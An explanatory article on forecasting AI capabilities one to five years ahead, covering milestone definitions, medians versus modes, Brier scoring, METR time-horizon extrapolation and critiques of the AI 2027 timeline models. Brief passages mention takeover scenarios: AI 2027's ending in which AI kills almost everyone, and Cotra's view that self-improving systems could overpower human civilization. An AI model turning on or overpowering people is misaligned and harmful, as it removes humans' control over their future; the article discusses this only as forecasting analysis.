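# Forecasting AI capabilities one to five years ahead, and judging confident predictions about machines not yet built

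## What a short-range AI forecast says and how it is scored

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability. Short-range forecasts look one to five years ahead. Forecasters include academics answering surveys, users of prediction platforms such as Metaculus, staff of AI companies, and small research groups that model AI progress.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that, within five years, expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive had moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Language models largely drafted this review, written for the research organisation RAND, and researchers checked it. In November 2026 some forecasters moved their dates closer still, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the pace of progress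 at the AI company Anthropic.

### The parts of a forecast

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown" of AI development. They write for the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Their forecast has four parts.

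The milestone, SAR, is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether the milestone has arrived. The rule is the weak part here, because no company is likely to face that choice, and an observer would have to infer what it would do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) offers a tighter test based on "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions and at choosing and interpreting experiments. If the system were placed in a present-day AI company, its research taste would have to match that of a staff in which every researcher was as good as the best one. That test is still a thought experiment, whereas a rule such as "a model scores 90% on a named test before the end of 2027, according to the organisation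 that runs the test" leaves little to argue about.

The forecast's stated probability is "likely", which presumably means more than 50%. A full forecast is a distribution that gives a probability for every possible date, and any single year a newspaper prints is a summary of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". He uses the same milestone and deadline as Lifland and colleagues, so the disagreement is real, though fairly small.

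The final part of the SAR forecast is its condition. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, the forecast lapses rather than fails, and nobody can score it. Such a slowdown could well happen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI and opposition from President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause, so they hope their own condition will not hold. They set no threshold for a "substantial" slowdown, so people could reasonably dispute whether the forecast still counted after a half-hearted one.

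### Most likely year, median and mean

Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief about some milestone like this:

| Period | Probability that it arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 85% |
| 2041–2080 | 15% | 100% |

Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027. Her median date falls in 2030, when the running total of her probabilities passes 50%. Her mean date, which weights every year by its probability, is about 2035 if she spreads each later block evenly over its years. All three figures describe the same belief. Although 2027 is her most likely year, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive then.

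The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution has a long late tail. If she stretches the last 15% of the probability out to 2140, the mean moves to about 2040, while the mode and median stay the same. If she thinks the milestone may never arrive, the mean has no finite value, which is a good reason to quote medians.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate an AI company's coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five for the first two, partly because the inputs to AI progress, such as chips, investment and skilled staff, may not keep growing at their present rate. If full automation doesn't arrive during the current build-up, the remaining progress could take much longer. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for undetected mistakes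 in the forecasting model.

The title of AI 2027 has caused a good deal of confusion because 2027 was not the team's median forecast. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that basically the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median to 2028 before publication, and that other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

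Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with newer figures of a different type and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to this comparison, and the arithmetic supports the objection. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Comparing the modal year of 2027 with the December 2030 median gives a shift of about three and a half years.

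### What the milestones mean

Four milestones recur in this field. The AI Futures Project defines the first three, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains in plain terms what an Automated Coder is. The tests all apply as if the system arrived in the present day.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone keeps the work going as fast as human coders without AI would |
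| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, it has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers; it must also qualify as an AC |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
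| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Roughly, AI that can do almost everything | No agreed test; Sarma and colleagues use "most economically valuable work" at or above human level |

The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term AGI because people define it in so many ways. When Kokotajlo and Lifland do give AGI dates, they mean something close to TED-AI.

Changing the milestone can move a forecast date by years even when the forecaster has learned nothing new. Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median forecast was mid-2032 for an AC and January 2035 for TED-AI.

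Surveys show far larger gaps. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date requires economic deployment as well as ability. This can only be part of the explanation, since the AI Futures Project quotes the survey as describing occupations becoming "fully automatable", which sounds like a question about ability. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues also report that framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

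Forecasters also disagree about how soon one milestone will follow another. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, and METR's findings about Anthropic were their largest single source of evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that those findings concern only the automation of AI research. A SAR might still need data from other fields that is slow to collect, in which case good evidence for an early SAR would be little help in predicting TED-AI. He is undecided about whether such a bottleneck exists, but argues that the findings give people who already believed in one no reason to change their view.

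### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that is certain and right scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

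Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. If the true chance of an event is 70%, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, answering 90% gives 0.25, and answering 100% gives 0.30.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance happen, about 20% of those she gave a 20% chance happen, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. If half the events in a set happen, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who answers either 90% or 10%, and whose events happen 90% and 10% of the time respectively, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

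A single outcome shows very little about which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%, and one forecaster answers 30% and another 70%. The worse forecaster gets the better score three times in ten, whenever the event happens. Over eleven independent questions of the same kind, the worse forecaster still comes out ahead about 8% of the time. People who forecast AI rarely have even eleven independent questions, because one trend can make many milestones arrive early or late together. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

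A distribution can be scored before its median date by checking at the end of each year whether the event has happened. The early answers carry little information, though. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. If they do not, he scores 0.0081 and a sceptic who said 2% scores 0.0004, which is almost no difference.

A surprise affects the score more, as a recent case shows. In August 2026 the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues later used METR's report to estimate a factor of 1.7. If that is right, the forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in twenty-five, so the score alone does not prove the model wrong, although its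 makers concluded that it was and looked for the fault. The outcome is also uncertain, because METR put the overall pace at about twice the historical rate but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace was at the low end of that range, the event did not occur.

### Three kinds of claim

Public warnings about AI often don't distinguish between claims about when a system will reach a certain test score, when a machine will have a given ability, and what that machine would then do.

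Forecasts of test scores mostly use two measures. The first is the time horizon, which METR introduced. METR grades each task by how long a human expert needs for it, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50% success completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Naam, who criticizes how forecasters use the measure, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% is the other usual success rate. The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

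Forecasts of such scores can routinely be checked within a year or two, because evaluators regularly publish new results. METR found, for example, that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Its central estimate is 1.9 times, and its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anyone who had put a probability on that a year ago could now calculate how accurate their forecast was. Even these forecasts can stop being useful, because leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

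To predict when a SAR or a TED-AI will arrive, a forecaster also has to judge what score would show the ability. For an Automated Coder, that means deciding what time horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo has asked whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. Two people can therefore agree on every test result so far and still differ by years on when the machine will arrive.

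A claim about how a machine will behave goes further than a claim about what it will be able to do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that AI systems emerging from a loop of self-improvement would be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her claim is about ability, and whether the systems would enter such a conflict has a separate probability. If someone gives a 50% chance that the machine exists by a certain date, and a 20% chance that it would then turn on people, the chance of both is 10%. A faster trend in test scores is a reason to raise the 50%, but is not by itself a reason to change the 20%.

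Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The deadline is close and either event would be obvious, but he gives no probability. If neither happens, that will be consistent with both a 5% chance and a 30% chance. Lifland worries that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months, which gives a clear window but leaves the event unclear. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

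## Extending measured trends

The simplest way to predict when AI will reach a milestone is to draw a line through past measurements and extend it. A forecaster can do this without knowing why the measured quantity has grown, but she needs years of consistent measurements, a threshold that marks the milestone, and the assumption that growth will continue as before.

### The case for extrapolation

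There is a good argument for extending a trend without modeling its causes. Progress in AI comes from chips, money, data, new training methods and many small engineering improvements, and nobody predicts all of these well. A measured trend already includes their combined effect. If one source of progress stops contributing and another takes over, the trend continues, while a forecast based on the first source alone would wrongly predict that progress stops.

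Moore's law is the usual precedent. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the density of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. The pattern held for more than fifty years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, although Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975.

In a more recent example, many AI researchers believed that language models were reaching a plateau (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026). This was a sensible belief, since making models ever larger had become very expensive. Then progress sped up after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It was the first of the "reasoning models", which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,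 fitted a straight line to test results up to the start of that month, deliberately choosing the worst moment for such a forecast. The line only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

The argument is strongest when a forecaster extends a long trend by a short distance. METR's time horizons run from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is more than 14 doublings in seven years, and reaching a horizon of one working month would take fewer than four more. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes METR's trend line as strikingly clear and takes this as a sign that the trend measures something real.

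People forget the trends that bent after a few years, so the famous examples are the ones that lasted, and they make extrapolation look safer than it is. A trend can also continue through several changes in what drives it and still stop when it loses something that has no substitute, such as growth in investment.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, which takes a person about 3 seconds, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it works out rules from examples and writes a program that uses them to convert data from one format to another. In an 8-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Software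 scores every answer.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR had no usable timings, its researchers estimated the length.

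Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the model takes.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task in this way:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

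At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so (t/h)^β = 1/4 and t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 0.6, t = 0.099h, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar ratio. METR's March 2026 figures give it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success rate |
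|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows come from the assumed shape of the curve. They include Claude Opus 4.6's estimated one-in-six success rate on month-long projects, which nobody has observed.

Results on very easy tasks also affect the estimate more than one would expect. The logistic curve gives a strong model an almost 100% chance of passing a trivial task. If the model fails a few of them through careless mistakes, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were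 strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

### Fitting the trend over time

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

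Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend line more than any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes.

OpenAI's o3, the newest model in that study, had a horizon of 110 minutes, above the trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, supported this. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR added longer tasks because most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. Using the new suite of 228 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

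*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, interprets it as showing growth of about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This is presumably because companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it is a small part of their computing budget, but later only as fast as the whole budget grows.

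The original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 207 days, would have been too slow as a forecast for early 2026. Extended from o3 in April 2025, it gives a horizon of about 5 hours in February 2026, while METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The miss is uncertain, though, because METR changed its task suite in between. Lee (2026) also points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

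### A worked extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone. A new employee often starts to be useful after about that long, so an AI system with a one-month time horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does.

Going from 12 hours to 167 hours means multiplying by 13.9, which takes 3.8 doublings. For a horizon of 167 hours at 80% success, the starting point is about 1.2 hours and the distance is 7.1 doublings. Counting from February 2026 gives these dates:

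| Doubling time | Period it comes from | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | April 2028 | February 2030 |

Fitting the trend to a different period moves the forecast date for 50% success by fifteen months, and requiring 80% success adds between ten months and almost two years. No choice of period is neutral. A short one reflects a recent change of pace but rests on few models, which is why Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based only on 2024 and 2025.

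Errors in the starting point also shift the forecast date. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from one end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 gives July 2026, which has already passed, and starting from the other end gives November 2027.

All three doubling times predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and mostly had less effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, so the table combines a corrected starting point with uncorrected rates. This changes the dates only slightly. Lowering the end of a two-year trend with an 89-day doubling time by 20% lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days, which delays the January 2027 date by roughly two weeks.

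In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about future changes in the trend and whether the tasks resemble real work. Their doubling time now gives April 2028 because Claude Opus 4.6 was so far above their trend line.

Other extrapolations have the same gap. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year, and gets a range of dates by refitting the line 10,000 times to random resamples of the models. The range accounts for uncertainty from the sample of models but not from METR's sample of tasks. A narrow band around an extrapolated line usually means only that the past points lie close to the line.

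### Extending a broader index

Time horizons are measured on one set of mostly software tasks. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind instead combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

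On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. (The published ECI expresses the same idea in larger numbers.) The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this trend by three years, to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028.

A score of 4.4 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues also converted it into a time horizon. A model's score predicts the logarithm of its METR horizon fairly well, and they forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their published formula converts a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks but 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean about four months of someone's job would badly underestimate the forecast.

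By the same formula, a horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a score of 3.74. If the best models' scores rise by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025, they will reach 3.74 around August 2027, or between March 2027 and January 2028 across the confidence interval. This estimate agrees well with the middle row of the table above but isn't independent support for it, because the conversion relies on METR's horizons.

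Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and caution that it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could flatten the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could steepen it. A single overall score also doesn't show how models differ by task. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on coding tests than their overall score predicts and worse on some tests involving images. The benchmarks also disproportionately test mathematics and reasoning.

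The trend may already have changed once. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to have one bend, they found it in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. They are cautious because their method also showed an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later found a clear speed-up in several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, but says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown almost twice as fast since October 2025. This could be another bend, which a line fitted to earlier years would have missed.

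### Whether growth is really exponential

Everything so far assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 data: a straight line, a quadratic that bends upwards, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four describe the past about equally well. Their average dates for two thresholds at 50% success are as follows:

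| Shape | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (superexponential growth) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The analysis uses 125 years as one possible requirement for an Automated Coder. Its dates are not directly comparable with those in the worked example, because it treats task difficulty differently and its data end before Claude Opus 4.6.

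If growth does not level off, the choice of shape for the trend line moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. The further a forecaster extends the line, the more her answer depends on a shape that the data did not determine. Whether growth levels off matters much more, and the data did not show that either.

METR's researchers replied in the comments. One pointed out that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. The analyst then refitted all four shapes to the full data, and they still fit almost equally well.

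The replies were more effective against a second claim, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The analyst had argued that METR measured success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, when it should have averaged over easy and hard tasks. METR's researchers answered that their curve already includes all the tasks near each length, and the analyst withdrew that part of the criticism. The estimates still differ widely. For what one METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 5 minutes averaged over all tasks and 110 minutes for typical ones. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Forecast dates based on 80% horizons therefore deserve more doubt than dates based on 50% horizons from the same data.

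Ge and colleagues argue for a plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, was on 6 June 2025. To explain this, they propose that a model's ability is the product of its basic skill and its skill at reasoning, each of which grows quickly and then levels off. The product of several such curves can look exponential for years, as long as new ones keep starting. They estimate that basic skill passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026.

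Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits the data with a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. As they partly acknowledge, that comparison favours the S-curve because the two fits minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so missing GPT-5's horizon by half adds a lot to the total, while missing GPT-2's by half adds almost nothing. METR measures errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so both misses count equally.

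Results from later models conflict with the simple S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If that point came around June 2025, when the best horizons were about 2 hours, the ceiling would be roughly 4 hours. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours in December 2025, and even the lower bound of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 hours. The idea of successive waves is still compatible with these results because it allows for a later plateau and for new waves. Ge and colleagues did not claim to have a rigorous forecast and also regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

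A different objection is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale whose steps are equal amounts of improvement, just as degrees Celsius are equal amounts of warmth. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take whatever shape best fit METR's data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimate of ability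 that does not use hours followed METR's trend closely.

Lewis's objection is weaker against a forecast whose milestone is itself a horizon. A prediction of a 167-hour horizon by June 2027 depends only on the series continuing. The objection is stronger against a prediction of what a system with that horizon could do, because the next doubling may represent a larger or smaller gain in ability than the last one.

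### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model passes some tasks and fails others that are clearly harder. By early 2026 the best models were passing some of METR's hardest tasks, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends very far upwards. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in the preceding months could be a statistical artefact, and David Rein of METR has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

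At this end of the scale, a handful of tasks can change the result. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered when it was written, so one or two extra passes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that the model was unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

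The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. The statistician who works with METR said people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. METR thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too long than too short, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

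In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement this caused online and METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. The result does not help to choose between the doubling times in the worked example, because extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6 with each of them gives a best horizon in May 2026 of about 16, 20 or 25 hours, all compatible with "at least 16". METR then published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. METR excludes models above 16 hours when it fits the trend, so the newest models no longer affected the line that people were extending.

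METR has since built a harder suite, and on 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some far longer than any in the old suite and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, which is further evidence against a plateau in 2025.

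Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. This matters when extending the trend to a Superhuman AI Researcher, because that milestone depends on research taste, and progress on tasks that software can score may be a poor guide to how fast research taste is improving.

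## Modelling the steps to an automated AI researcher

Extending a trend predicts when AI will reach a given test score. To predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, the AI Futures Project models the steps to it: which abilities AI still lacks, how fast each is improving, and how much each advance speeds up work on the next. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph a great place to start a forecast. The model then adds factors the line leaves out, including AI's own help with AI research and limits on chips and investment.

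The AI Futures Project argues that there is no expert consensus to defer to, and that it is hard to combine so many considerations without putting numbers on them. With a model, outsiders can also see what a forecast depends on and replace any input they disagree with. The group thinks that extrapolating trends with numbers has a better record than intuition alone, but it doesn't fully trust its model and says it guessed many of the inputs.

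Earlier models of this type started from the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a brain, and her median date for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI automating AI research and got a date of 2040 for AGI. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project used AI systems' test results instead of the comparison with the brain.

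### The two models behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will reach a milestone called the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the Automated Coder (AC). At that milestone, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

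Their simpler model, time-horizon extension, starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. The horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches the length that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median guess for that length was 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Both gave a 45–50% probability to steady doubling, 40–45% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the remaining 10% to slower growth.

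With 2,000 working hours to a year, the central values give these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. Finally, they brought the date forward because AI would speed up research along the way. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and the simulated speed rose gradually towards that figure. He ran the simulation many times, drawing each input from its range, and got a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

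Lifland preferred the other model, benchmarks and gaps. It starts with the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research tasks that software can score. It then adds time for each difference between those tasks and real work at an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, used the same model with its own estimates. The median sizes of the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were as follows:

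| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| The specific work of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Much higher speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
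| Simple total | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Lifland's median date from this model was December 2028. FutureSearch called the method clever in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* but got January 2032. Both used the same range of dates for RE-Bench, so most of the three-year difference comes from how large they thought the gaps were. They disagreed most about work without clear feedback, which is also where AI did worst in METR's newer tests.

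*Comments on AI 2027* discusses the objection that people always discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed, and replies that earlier tests were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder needs, although people did once treat chess as a test of general intelligence. Lifland's "anything else" row allows five and a half months for undiscovered gaps, which seems short judging by past experience.

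### The criticism of mid-2025

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long examination of the models and their code under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

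The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon at the end of 2028, whatever its starting horizon and whatever task length a superhuman coder needs to handle. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

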